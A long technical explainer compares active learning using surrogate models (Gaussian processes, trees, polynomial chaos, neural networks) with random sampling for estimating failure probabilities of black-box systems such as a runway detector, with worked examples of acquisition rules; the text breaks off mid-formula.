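# Choosing verification tests by model uncertainty: active learning compared with random sampling for black-box systems

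## Verifying a system by running it, and what random sampling can show

Active learning is a way to choose tests when verifying an engineered system. The tester runs the system on a few inputs, fits a fast statistical model to the results, and uses the model's uncertainty to pick the next input. The simpler alternative is to pick inputs at random. Random testing needs no model, and it is easy to state what its results prove. But it may take tens of thousands of runs, and for some systems each run is a long simulation or a real flight. Engineers use active learning to try to verify a system with far fewer runs, though it doesn't always work and it requires them to trust the model.

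### The system and its inputs

A black-box system is one that the tester examines only by giving it inputs and observing its outputs. Its internals are sometimes secret, but often they are available and don't help the tester. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) counts any system too complex to reason about explicitly as a black box, and its standard example is a large neural network.

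*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) tests one such network, a runway detector. The detector marks the corners of the runway in an image from a forward-facing camera, so that an aircraft landing itself can work out its position. A flight simulator supplied the images. Two numbers describe each approach: the distance to the runway, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles, and the angle of the glide path, from 1 to 7 degrees. The input space is the rectangle containing all such pairs.

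Approaches aren't spread evenly over that rectangle, since most follow a glide path near 3 degrees. The operating distribution is the tester's estimate of how likely each input is to occur in use. For the angle, Moss and colleagues used a bell curve centred on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of half a degree. For the distance, they used a curve that rises towards the runway, because a detection matters more as the aircraft gets closer. They warn that the failure probability they calculate depends heavily on these choices.

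The detector fails when it misses a runway that is there, so each test gives a yes-or-no result. Many systems also allow a safety margin, a number measuring how far a run was from violating the requirement, with zero or below meaning failure. Corso and colleagues, for example, use the rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The margin at each moment is the larger of two numbers, the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100, and the safety margin for the flight is the smallest of these values. Two aircraft that pass 700 feet apart at the same height score 200. The runway detector as tested has no safety margin, though a tester could make one by subtracting the distance between the predicted and true corners from an allowed error. This would be useful because a small positive margin suggests that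 nearby inputs might fail, which a result of "detected" doesn't show.

A failure region is a connected set of inputs on which the system fails. A system may have several. For example, a detector could miss the runway on steep approaches from far out and on very shallow approaches close in, but work everywhere between. The failure boundary separates failing inputs from safe ones. Structural engineers, who study the same problem for structures under uncertain loads, call this boundary the limit state.

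### What the tester wants to know

Asking whether a system is safe can mean at least four things, and Corso and colleagues define three of them. The first is falsification, the search for any one input that makes the system fail. The second is finding the most likely failure, which is the failing input with the highest probability under the operating distribution. The third is estimating the failure probability, which is the chance that an input drawn from that distribution makes the system fail. Control engineers often want a fourth, which is to divide all the possible operating conditions into safe and unsafe ones. *Active Sampling-Based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) sets out to do this.

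The best next test depends on which of these the tester wants. Suppose the detector has just missed the runway on a 7-degree approach from 4 miles out. A tester who only wants to falsify the system can stop. A tester looking for the most likely failure should now try approaches closer to 3 degrees and nearer the runway. The miss adds almost nothing to an estimate of the failure probability, because 7 degrees is eight standard deviations from the usual glide path. A tester estimating that probability can ignore the parts of the failure boundary where aircraft hardly ever fly, but mapping the safe region requires tracing the whole boundary, including steep approaches.

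Moss and colleagues showed on an invented problem with two square failure regions that a method that finds more failures can give a worse estimate of the failure probability. They compared several ways of choosing 90 runs. When they picked inputs where their model predicted failure, 71% of the runs failed, but the estimated failure probability was off by 22%. When they picked likely inputs where the model was least certain, only 4% of the runs failed, and the estimate was off by about 4%. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes a related problem with falsification methods, which tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

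### Random sampling

Random sampling, which engineers usually call Monte Carlo simulation, here means drawing test inputs independently from the operating distribution. The tester draws n inputs, runs the system on each, counts the failures, k, and estimates the failure probability p as k/n. On average over many repetitions, this estimate equals p. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which the tester approximates by substituting k/n for the unknown p. If the detector misses 12 runways in 2,000 approaches, the estimate is 0.6%, with a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points.

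A precise estimate takes many runs. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) adds that the number of runs needed grows as 1/p, where p is the failure probability. Getting the standard error down to a tenth of p takes about 100/p runs, or a million runs for a failure probability of 1 in 10,000.

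Often a certificate only needs to show that p lies below some ceiling, which can be done with an exact binomial bound. With k failures in n runs, the 95% upper bound is the failure probability U at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures would be exactly 5%. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Classical (Frequentist) Analysis Implemented in RADS* gives the general formula, and the upper end of its 90% interval is this one-sided 95% bound. The formula assumes that the runs are independent and equally likely to fail.

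When no run fails, the bound U is simple to calculate. If the failure probability is U, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − U)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − U) = −2.996. For small U, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so n tests without a failure bound the failure probability at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The bound never reaches zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a 1995 note in the *BMJ*, made that point to surgeons who were claiming zero mortality for their series of keyhole operations.

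Suppose a regulator wants the detector's failure probability to be below 1 in 10,000, and one simulated approach takes three minutes. The tester needs about 30,000 runs without a miss, which take about 62 days to simulate. If one miss is allowed, the tester needs about 47,400 runs, which take about 99 days.

A detector that exceeds the regulator's requirement can also still be likely to fail the 62-day test. One that misses once in 20,000 approaches on average is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a miss. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to be about 28 times better than required.

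The number of runs required also depends on the formula. For the case of no failures, Corso and colleagues give a bound from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, under which the chance that p is at least p₀ is no more than 2exp(−2np₀²). Keeping that chance to 5% for a p₀ of 1 in 10,000 takes about 184 million runs. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, however widely it varies, so it doesn't take into account that test outcomes hardly vary when failures are rare. The binomial bound is therefore the better choice for rare failures.

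Random sampling takes many runs, but it is a strong baseline. Its standard error depends only on p and n, so a system with two hundred inputs needs no more runs than a system with two. The tester doesn't have to assume anything about the shape of the failure regions or how smoothly the system behaves. Because no run depends on the result of another, a hundred computers can finish the 62 days of work in 15 hours. The operating distribution has to be right, as it does for any estimate of a failure probability.

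The weakness of random sampling is that very few runs produce a failure. If the detector fails once in 10,000 approaches, 30,000 runs will turn up about three misses. About 95% of the runs will have glide angles between 2 and 4 degrees, so only 5% will cover the other two-thirds of the range. After two months, the tester will have a decent bound on the failure rate but only about three failures to help an engineer fix the detector. Variants such as importance sampling, which draws inputs from another distribution and reweights the results, need fewer runs. *Active learning for structural reliability* (Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret, 2021) puts the number at 1,000 to 10,000, which is still too many for a slow simulation.

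### Spreading the tests evenly

The other baseline is a space-filling design, a set of inputs that the tester spreads evenly over the input space before running anything. A grid is the obvious example. A Latin hypercube of n tests cuts each input variable's range into n equal slices and places the tests so that every slice holds exactly one. A Sobol sequence is a fixed list of points whose early points cover the space fairly evenly and whose later points fill the gaps. Corso and colleagues recommend using measures of evenness to decide when to stop testing if failures are extremely rare or nobody has an operating distribution. One such measure, dispersion, is the radius of the largest ball that fits in the input space without touching a test.

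For the runway detector, a grid with steps of 0.1 degrees and 0.1 miles has 2,440 points and takes five days to run. It covers the steep and shallow approaches that random sampling rarely tests, but it would miss a failure region small enough to fit between the points. Each added input also multiplies the number of runs. Moss and colleagues suggest adding roll angle, time of day and weather, and roll angle alone, in 20 steps, would bring the grid to 48,800 runs, more than random sampling needed for its bound.

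The tester also can't use the fraction of grid points that fail as the failure probability. That fraction counts a miss at 7 degrees as much as a miss at 3, though the two angles may not be equally likely in operation, so each result needs to be weighted by the operating distribution. The binomial bound doesn't apply either, because the grid points are not independent draws.

Even so, active learning should have to outperform evenly spread tests as well as random ones. *Response-balanced sampling relocates rather than improves accuracy in slope-stability surrogates* (2026) cites a comparison by Su and colleagues on 16 benchmark problems, in which active learning showed no systematic improvement over a uniform space-filling design. Those problems involved estimating the whole distribution of a system's output. A failure probability depends only on which side of the failure boundary each input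 lies, which leaves more room for concentrating the runs.

### Letting earlier results choose the next test

Quindlen and colleagues argue for concentrating the runs where they are most informative. Saturating the space with designed experiments is the simple way to get a good map, but the simulation budget is limited, and nobody knows which runs are informative until they have made many of them. Active learning addresses this by choosing a few runs, learning from the results, and then choosing more.

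The idea came to verification from several fields. Moustapha and colleagues trace the engineering side to the late 1980s, when structural engineers began fitting simple polynomials to carefully designed sets of computer experiments and using the polynomials in place of slow simulations. In 1990 Bucher and Bourgund did this in two stages, first making a rough fit to locate the most probable failure, then fitting again close to that point. Machine learning contributed the practice of using the fitted model to choose which data to collect next. Optimisation contributed a formula for scoring candidate inputs, published in 1998 for finding the best value of a function that is slow to evaluate, which others later adapted to finding a boundary. Bichon and colleagues built a reliability method on the adapted formula in 2008. Echard and colleagues followed in 2011 with AK-MCS, short for active Kriging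 Monte Carlo simulation. Most of the methods that Moustapha and colleagues surveyed ten years later modify parts of these two methods.

The methods share a loop, which for the runway detector would go like this:

1. Run the detector on a small space-filling set of approaches, typically a few tens.
2. Fit a surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts the outcome of runs not yet made. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted mean and a standard deviation at every input.
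3. Score a large pool of candidate approaches with an acquisition criterion, a formula that ranks them by how useful a run would be. An approach at 3.8 degrees where the surrogate gives even odds of a miss might score high, and one at 3 degrees surrounded by successful detections would score low.
4. Run the detector on the best-scoring approach.
5. Add the result to the data, refit the surrogate and go back to scoring, until the budget runs out or the estimate settles.

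In AK-MCS, the pool of candidates is a large random sample from the operating distribution. The method estimates the failure probability as the share of the pool for which the surrogate predicts a safety margin of zero or below (Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot, 2026, *AK-MCS-C2*). This is k/n again, with k now counting predicted failures. Predictions take very little compute, so n can run into the millions, which makes the sampling error very small. The surrogate's own error remains, and the binomial bound doesn't cover it. The surrogate gives an uncertainty for each prediction, but Jaber and colleagues point out that this figure relies on the surrogate's own assumptions and doesn't guarantee anything about the true error.

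## How a surrogate model expresses its uncertainty

Those assumptions are easiest to see in a Gaussian process, which recent methods such as *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) still use as their surrogate. Before any runs, a Gaussian process assigns a wide bell curve to the safety margin at each input and assumes that nearby inputs have similar margins. Each run then determines the margin at one input and narrows the bell curves at nearby inputs.

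### The two formulas

The tester has to supply a prior mean and a kernel. The prior mean is a guess at the margin before any runs, and it is usually zero. The kernel, k(x, x′), is a formula for the covariance between the margins at two inputs, meaning how closely they move together. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here σ² is the prior variance, which sets how far margins typically differ from the prior mean. The length scale, ℓ, is the distance over which margins stay similar. With ℓ = 1, the correlation between two margins is 0.61 at a distance of 1, 0.14 at a distance of 2 and almost 0 at a distance of 4. A system with several inputs can have a separate length scale for each, as in *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025). For example, the detector's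 margin might change quickly with glide angle and slowly with time of day.

Suppose the tester has made n runs and put their margins in a list, y. With a prior mean of zero, the predicted mean and variance at a new input x are:

μ(x) = cᵀK⁻¹y

s²(x) = k(x, x) − cᵀK⁻¹c

The list c holds the covariances between the new input x and each of the n runs, and K is the n × n table of covariances among the runs. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed margins. Runs close to x get more weight through c, and K⁻¹ discounts runs that are close together because they largely repeat each other. In the variance, k(x, x) is the uncertainty before any runs, and the term after the minus sign is how much the runs reduce it.

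The variance formula doesn't include the margins y. As long as the kernel settings stay fixed, s depends on which inputs the tester ran and is the same whether those runs passed or failed.

### Two runs worked by hand

A hypothetical version of the runway detector returns a safety margin, and x is the number of degrees by which the glide angle exceeds 3. One run at 3 degrees (x = 0) gives a margin of +1, and one at 5 degrees (x = 2) gives −1. With σ² = 1 and ℓ = 1, the covariance between the two runs is exp(−2), or 0.135.

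At 4 degrees (x = 1), the covariance with each run is exp(−½), or 0.607. The two margins cancel, so the mean is 0. The variance is 1 − 2 × 0.607² / (1 + 0.135) = 0.352, so the standard deviation is 0.59.

At 7 degrees (x = 4), the covariances are 0.0003 with the run at 3 degrees and 0.135 with the run at 5 degrees. Multiplying K⁻¹ by y gives the weights 1.157 and −1.157, so the mean is 1.157 × (0.0003 − 0.135), or about −0.16. The two runs reduce the variance by only 0.019, leaving a standard deviation of 0.99.

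The predicted chance of failure is the share of the bell curve below zero, Φ(−μ/s), where μ and s are the curve's mean and standard deviation and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It is 50% at 4 degrees and 56% at 7 degrees.

These figures are close but have different causes. The 4-degree input lies between a pass and a failure, so the failure boundary is probably nearby. At 7 degrees the surrogate has almost no information, and a prior mean of zero gives every untested input even odds of failing. The standard deviation distinguishes the two cases, so many rules for choosing the next test use both μ and s.

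If the run at 5 degrees had also returned +1, the standard deviation at 4 degrees would still be 0.59, but the mean there would rise to 1.07 and the chance of failure would drop to about 4%.

### Fitting the kernel settings

The length scale of 1 was only an assumption, and the predictions depend heavily on it. With a length scale of 2, the same two runs give a 95% chance of failure at 7 degrees instead of 56%, and the standard deviation at 4 degrees drops from 0.59 to 0.17. With a length scale of 0.5, the standard deviation at 4 degrees is 0.98, almost what it would be without any runs.

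Testers usually choose the settings by maximum likelihood, which means picking the values under which the observed margins would have been most probable. The quantity to maximise is:

−½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ log det K − (n/2) log 2π

The first term is low when the margins are unlikely under the chosen settings, for example when two neighbouring runs differ sharply despite a long length scale. The second term penalises flexibility, because a short length scale allows almost any pattern of results and makes the determinant of K larger. The *Gaussian Process Inference* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning describes these as terms for model fit and model complexity, which together amount to a version of Occam's razor.

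Maximum likelihood needs more than a few runs. For the margins +1 and −1 above, the likelihood keeps rising as the length scale shrinks towards zero, where a run at one angle carries no information about any other. If both margins had been +1, the likelihood would rise without limit as the length scale grew, and the surrogate would end up predicting a margin of +1 at every angle with no uncertainty. Even with plenty of runs, the formula for s treats the fitted settings as exact. A wrong length scale can make a tester miss failures, as later examples show.

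Some testers fix the kernel's parameters in advance instead of fitting them to data. Moss and colleagues set both the length scale and the prior standard deviation to about 0.9. They also chose a rougher kernel, the Matérn 1/2, because it allows more variation between neighbouring inputs.

### Randomness in the system

So far, a repeated run has always given the same margin, but if the simulator includes random gusts, two approaches at the same angle will give different margins. The surrogate's s measures model uncertainty, which comes from a lack of runs and shrinks as the tester adds more, while the scatter from the gusts remains no matter how many runs the tester adds.

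A noise term separates uncertainty about the average margin from the scatter between runs. *Closed-Loop Statistical Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems Subject to Parametric Uncertainties* (Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the margins of repeated runs at any input are normally distributed around an average, with standard deviation τ. It replaces K in both formulas with K + τ²I, which adds τ² to each entry on the table's diagonal. The mean μ and standard deviation s then describe the average margin at x, and the chance that the next run there fails is Φ(−μ/√(s² + τ²)).

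In the hand example, the surrogate without noise has a mean of 1 and no uncertainty at 3 degrees, because the tester has already run that angle. With noise of τ = 0.5, the mean there becomes 0.78 and s becomes 0.45. The average margin at 3 degrees then has a 4% chance of being below zero, but the next approach at that angle has a 12% chance of failing. If the tester simulated 1,000 approaches at 3 degrees and they averaged +1, s would fall to about 0.02, but about 2.3% of approaches would still fail.

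Researchers disagree about whether a failure probability should include this scatter. Quindlen and colleagues include it. In *Reliability analysis for data-driven noisy models using active learning*, Pires, Moustapha and colleagues (2024) treat it as contamination and use the surrogate to remove it. They point out that plain random sampling converges on the noisy failure probability, which is generally higher than the noise-free one. For example, if margins across the operating distribution form a bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the failure probability is 0.13%, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises it to 0.36%.

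Removing the noise makes sense if it comes from numerical error in an airflow simulation, because a real aircraft never encounters that error. But Pires and colleagues also list wind turbines among their noisy models, because different wind fields with the same average speed produce different loads. Real turbines encounter those wind fields, and some could break a turbine, so averaging them out would give an unconservative estimate, meaning one below the true failure probability.

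The tester can estimate τ by maximum likelihood along with the kernel settings, or by repeating runs at one input. Both groups assume the scatter is the same size everywhere. If gusts vary the results more on steep approaches, the surrogate will understate the randomness there and overstate it elsewhere.

### Runs that only pass or fail

The actual detector reports only whether it found the runway, but a Gaussian process predicts numbers of any size. Moss and colleagues therefore convert each result to log odds. They score a miss as 1 and a detection as 0, change these scores slightly to 1 − ε and ε, and take log(p/(1 − p)) of each adjusted score p. With ε = 0.01, a miss becomes +4.6 and a detection −4.6. They fit an ordinary Gaussian process to these numbers and convert its predictions back to probabilities with the logistic curve. For an input far from every tested input, the model predicts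 log odds of 0, or a 50% chance of failure.

This keeps the arithmetic as simple as before, but the probabilities depend on ε. With a detection at 3 degrees, a miss at 5 and the same kernel as in the hand example, converting the mean log odds at 7 degrees gives a 68% chance of failure if ε = 0.01 and 75% if ε = 0.001. The predicted failure boundary doesn't move, because it lies where the log odds are zero. The surrogate's boundary is therefore easier to defend than a claim such as "this approach has a 68% chance of failing".

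A simpler option is to fit the Gaussian process directly to the zeros and ones, as a least-squares classifier. If the system fails with probability p at some input, a prediction f has an expected squared error of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f = p. So the best least-squares prediction is the failure probability. *Classification*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture notes, says that this holds for a very flexible model with a lot of data. It also says that with a fixed set of basis functions, it is easy to find examples where least squares separates the two classes badly. The predictions can also fall below 0 or rise above 1.

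A full Gaussian process classifier avoids these problems by modelling pass and fail as a binary outcome, but it has no exact formula and needs a slower approximation. *An Active Learning Reliability Method for Systems with Partially Defined Performance Functions* (2022) uses one for systems that return a margin at only some inputs. The method multiplies Φ(−μ/s), from an ordinary Gaussian process, by the classifier's probability that a margin exists.

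Pass/fail results also make it hard to separate model uncertainty from randomness. A detector that misses once at 5 degrees might always fail there, or might fail one time in ten. Quindlen and colleagues note that pass/fail data require several runs at every input to tell these cases apart. Estimating a 10% failure rate with a standard error of 3 percentage points takes 100 runs at that angle. Margins need fewer runs because the surrogate can estimate the scatter from single runs at many inputs.

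### Surrogates for larger problems

Fitting a Gaussian process means inverting the n × n table K. The work grows with the cube of the number of runs, so doubling the runs makes each fit eight times slower. This matters less when the runs themselves are slow. At three minutes a run, 1,000 runs take 50 hours, while one fit takes about a billion operations, or roughly a second. With 100,000 runs, though, K alone would fill about 80 gigabytes of memory.

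One alternative is a tree model, which divides the input space into boxes and fits a very simple model in each. *Dynamic Trees for Learning and Design* (Taddy, Gramacy and Polson, 2009) uses a large collection of such trees, called particles, with 1,000 in its first examples. When a new result arrives, the method copies the trees that predicted it well and drops those that predicted it badly. Each surviving tree can then split the box containing the new run, merge it with its neighbour or leave it unchanged. Because only that part of the tree changes, an update takes much less computation than refitting a Gaussian process.

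The uncertainty comes partly from disagreement among the trees and partly from the runs inside each box. If a box holds n runs and predicts a constant margin, its predictive variance is roughly the sample variance times (1 + 1/n). The 1/n term accounts for uncertainty about the box's average, which shrinks with more runs. The 1 accounts for scatter within the box, which combines randomness in the system with any real slope in the margin across the box. For pass/fail data, the estimated chance of failure in a box with z failures in n runs is (z + ½)/(n + 1), so nine detections and no misses give 5%.

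Trees cope well with sudden changes in behaviour, which a Gaussian process with a single length scale tends to smooth over. However, their predictions are not smooth and vary somewhat with the order of the data. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann (2024) use these trees to analyse a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft. He and Schumann call the trees a dynamic Gaussian process model, but the boxes that Taddy and colleagues describe hold constants, straight-line fits or counts. The formulas for μ and s above therefore don't apply to them.

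Another option is polynomial chaos, a fairly ordinary polynomial fit despite its name. It models the margin as a weighted sum of polynomials suited to the operating distribution and finds the weights by least squares. A full cubic has 10 terms for two inputs and 1,771 for twenty, so practical versions keep only the terms that matter.

A polynomial chaos expansion gives one prediction at each input and no standard deviation. *An active-learning algorithm that combines sparse polynomial chaos expansions and bootstrap* (Marelli and Sudret, 2017) estimates the uncertainty by resampling. The method draws N runs with replacement from the original N, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and refits the polynomial. The paper's illustration repeats this 100 times. If 30 of the 100 polynomials predict failure at some input, the estimated chance of failure there is 30%. Each polynomial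 also gives its own estimate of the overall failure probability, and the spread of these estimates shows how uncertain that probability is.

The resampling requires refitting the polynomials but no new runs of the system. A faster version chooses the polynomial terms once and recalculates only their weights, though Marelli and Sudret recommend the full procedure when a single run takes several hours. They stop testing when the highest and lowest estimates of the failure probability differ by no more than about 5% to 15% of the main estimate, twice in a row. This rule checks only that the polynomials agree, so it can be met when they are all wrong. If no run has landed near a failure region, all 100 may predict that the region is safe, whereas a Gaussian process would at least show a larger standard deviation there.

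Neural networks suit problems with many inputs and many runs. An ordinary network gives only a single prediction, but there are several ways to add an uncertainty estimate. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and uses the spread of their predictions, which multiplies the training computation by the number of networks. A Bayesian neural network puts a probability distribution on the network's weights. Calculating this distribution exactly is impractical for all but very small networks, so practitioners approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, repeats the prediction many times with random parts of a single network switched off.

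*Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference*, a March 2026 review by Roberts, Dietze and Huggins, lists these and several other methods without ranking them, and says that the Bayesian versions still need significant approximations in practice. Training an ensemble does not force its networks to disagree in regions without runs, whereas a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel automatically returns to its prior uncertainty there.

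In *A fast Bayesian surrogate for the photon flux in ultra-peripheral collisions*, Ragoni and Seger (2026) replaced a slow integral in particle physics with a neural surrogate that used Monte Carlo dropout. They chose new training points where the network was most uncertain. Training took about 30 minutes on one processor core with about 2,000 points, and each prediction then took less than a millisecond. Collecting 2,000 points from the runway detector, at three minutes per run, would take 100 hours.

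Ragoni and Seger's predictions came within 2% of the exact integrals on average, inside a 68% band of about 23%. But they attribute the width of that band to uncertain measurements of the atomic nucleus, which are inputs to the calculation. The close agreement is good evidence that the predictions are accurate, but it does very little to show that dropout measures the network's own error correctly.

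### Checking the uncertainty

A surrogate is well calibrated if its stated uncertainty matches its actual errors. About 95% of true margins should fall within two standard deviations of the predicted mean, and about a fifth of the inputs with a predicted 20% chance of failure should fail. Roberts and colleagues recommend cross-validation, which means leaving out some runs, refitting the surrogate and predicting the missing results. In the hand example, when the run at 5 degrees is left out, the surrogate predicts a margin of 0.14 there with a standard deviation of 0.99. The true margin of −1 is 1.1 standard deviations away, which is consistent with the stated uncertainty.

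Ragoni and Seger used a held-out set and scored each prediction by its negative log-likelihood, ½ log(2πs²) + (y − μ)²/2s², where μ and s are the predicted mean and standard deviation, y is the true value, and lower is better. Overconfident predictions score poorly. If the prediction is 0 and the truth is 0.5, a stated standard deviation of 0.1 scores 11.1, while 0.5 scores 0.7. Taddy and colleagues instead score each new result against the prediction made just before it arrived, which needs no extra runs. In active learning, however, those results come from inputs selected using the surrogate, so a good score may not carry over to the rest of the input space.

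A small held-out set will also often fail to show that an uncertainty band is too narrow. With 20 held-out runs, a band that covers 95% of results should miss about one. A band that covers only 80% would still miss two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

Quindlen and colleagues consider held-out sets wasteful because the surrogate can't use the runs in them. They turn to Chebyshev's inequality, which says that the chance of a predicted probability being wrong by at least *a* is no more than *V*/*a*², where *V* is the variance of that probability. But *V* comes from the surrogate, and they can only approximate it. They advise against putting the approximation straight into the inequality, and instead use the approximation to find inputs where the predictions are least reliable.

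Good calibration on average can also hide errors where they matter. Writing about a related use of surrogates, Roberts and colleagues warn that a model can be accurate overall and still fail in the small region of the input space that determines the answer. For a failure probability, that region is the part of the failure boundary where the system often operates. If only 2% of held-out approaches fall near it, a set of 100 will contain about two such approaches.

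## Rules for choosing the next test

If only 2 in 100 approaches fall near the part of the boundary that matters, the tester has a good reason to pick runs deliberately. An acquisition criterion does this by turning the surrogate's predicted margin, μ, and its standard deviation, s, into a score for each input. A run near the predicted boundary corrects the surrogate where its errors matter most. A run far from all the others might turn up a failure region that nobody knew about. Each criterion trades one against the other in its own way, and the results can differ a lot. Take four hypothetical candidates:

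| Candidate | Predicted margin μ | Standard deviation s | Predicted chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 16% |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 16% |
| C | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.3% |
| D | 0.05 | 0.2 | 40% |

The surrogate predicts that all four will pass. Depending on the rule, any one of them could be the next test.

### Reducing uncertainty about the margin

The simplest rule is to run the input with the largest s, which here is C. This suits a tester who wants accurate margins everywhere. But C's predicted margin is two standard deviations above zero, so the run will probably just confirm a pass. In *Active Sampling for Closed-loop Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017) object that the rule doesn't address the main question of whether the margin is above zero.

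It also makes very little use of earlier results. With fixed kernel settings, a tester could work out the whole sequence of tests before the first run, because s doesn't depend on the observed margins. The result is a kind of space-filling design that tends to put runs at the edges. In the earlier hand example, with runs at 3 and 5 degrees, s is largest at 1 and 7 degrees, the two ends of the range.

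### Reducing uncertainty about pass or fail

A tester who only needs to know which side of the boundary each input lies on can test where the predicted margin is near zero. The closest-mean rule picks the input with the smallest |μ|, which is A. Quindlen and colleagues trace this rule to support vector machines, a type of classifier. However, the surrogate's uncertainty about A's margin is already only about ±0.04, so testing A would settle its own result but barely change the predicted boundary elsewhere. Once the surrogate has found one failure region, the rule can also keep choosing inputs around that region's edge instead of exploring for others.

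AK-MCS, the engineering method from 2011, divides by the standard deviation:

U(x) = |μ(x)| / s(x)

The rule picks the candidate with the smallest U as the next test. The surrogate predicts a pass when μ is above zero and a failure otherwise, so its prediction is wrong if the true margin is on the other side of zero from μ. The probability of this is Φ(−U), so the candidate with the smallest U has the prediction most likely to be wrong. Here that candidate is D, with a U of 0.25 and a 40% chance of a wrong prediction.

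U does not measure how much a run would change the surrogate. A and B both have a U of 1 and a 16% chance of being wrong, but a run at A will probably shift the predicted margin by a few hundredths, while a run at B could shift it by one unit or more. U is also zero everywhere on the predicted boundary, including places where the surrogate is already accurate.

Quindlen and colleagues use the entropy of the pass/fail prediction instead. If q is the predicted chance of failure, this is

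H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Entropy equals 1 bit when q is 50% and 0 when the result is certain. A run without noise removes all the entropy at its input, so the next test is run at the input where entropy is highest. *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability* (2021) uses the same formula with natural logarithms to make a surrogate accurate near the boundary before using it for importance sampling. With a Gaussian process, entropy rises whenever U falls, so the candidate with the highest entropy is always the one with the lowest U.

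U may not give the right chance of a wrong prediction when a requirement has both an upper and a lower limit. In *Quantifying Local Model Validity using Active Learning*, Lämmle, Bogoclu and colleagues (2024) look for inputs where a model's error stays between −ξ and +ξ. Their surrogate predicts the error, and the margin is ξ − |error|. If the predicted error follows a normal distribution, the margin follows a folded one, so Φ(−U) no longer gives the right probability. They calculate the chance of a wrong prediction directly and add a small allowance around the boundary to encourage exploration. A tester would face the same problem with an autopilot that must hold its altitude to within 35 feet, if the surrogate predicted the altitude error instead of the margin.

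The straddle score, which Bryan and colleagues published in 2005, is

1.96 s(x) − |μ(x)|

The score is how far the 95% interval for the margin extends past zero. At B the interval runs from −0.96 to 2.96, so the score is 0.96. D's interval extends only to −0.34. The rule picks B because B might fail badly, even though D is more likely to fail. An input far from every run has a predicted margin near zero and the largest possible s, so it scores close to the maximum. The rule therefore explores most of the input space before it concentrates on the boundary. In the hand example it scores 7 degrees (1.78) higher than 4 degrees (1.16), whereas U picks 4 degrees, where the predicted margin is exactly zero.

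The expected feasibility function is the formula that Bichon and colleagues built their 2008 method on. It places a band of half-width ε around zero and calculates how deep inside the band the margin will fall on average, counting anything outside as zero:

EFF(x) = E[max(ε − |margin|, 0)]

Moustapha and colleagues set ε to 2s, which makes the score s times a number that depends only on U: 1.22 when U is 0, 0.92 when U is 1 and 0.38 when U is 2. B scores highest again. The weakness of multiplying by s is that C, which almost certainly passes, comes second with 0.57, ahead of D with 0.24.

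### Reducing uncertainty about a pass probability

If random gusts make repeated runs differ, the tester wants to know the probability of passing at each input. Quindlen and colleagues choose runs that reduce the variance of that predicted probability. They approximate the variance as

V(x) ≈ s² exp(−μ²/τ²) / (2πτ²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the scatter between runs. One more run at x would reduce the model's own variance there from s² to s²τ²/(s² + τ²). The expected fall in V is therefore V(x) × s²/(s² + τ²), and they run the input where this is largest. The calculation needs no refitting.

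With τ = 0.5, the rule picks B. D's predicted margin is closer to zero, but one noisy run would reduce s from 1.0 to 0.45 at B and only from 0.2 to 0.19 at D.

The approximation can be very inaccurate when s is large compared with τ. Its exponential term depends on μ and τ but not on s, so an input whose μ is several τ from zero scores almost zero, however uncertain its margin is. The exact variance of the pass probability is 0.017 at C and 0.022 at D. The approximation gives a reasonable 0.025 at D but effectively zero at C. This rule can therefore be unreliable early in testing a nearly noise-free system, when most inputs resemble C.

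The table shows the score each rule gives the four candidates.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest standard deviation | 0.02 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | C |
| Mean closest to zero | 0.02 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.05 | A |
| Smallest U | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 | D |
| Largest straddle score | 0.02 | 0.96 | −0.06 | 0.34 | B |
| Largest expected feasibility | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.24 | B |
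| Largest fall in pass-probability variance (τ = 0.5) | 0.0000 | 0.0093 | 0.0000 | 0.0035 | B |

Only A looks like a poor choice in nearly every situation. *Active Learning of Computer Experiment with both Quantitative and Qualitative Inputs* (2025) compared five boundary-finding rules and found that none was consistently best.

### Looking one step ahead

All the scores so far measure uncertainty at the candidate itself, but a run also reduces uncertainty at nearby inputs. Integrated variance reduction adds up this effect. Let v(x′, x) be the covariance between the margins at x′ and x, given the runs so far, and let w(x′) be the density of the operating distribution. A run at x reduces the variance at x′ by v(x′, x)²/(s²(x) + τ²), so the rule maximises

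∫ [v(x′, x)² / (s²(x) + τ²)] w(x′) dx′

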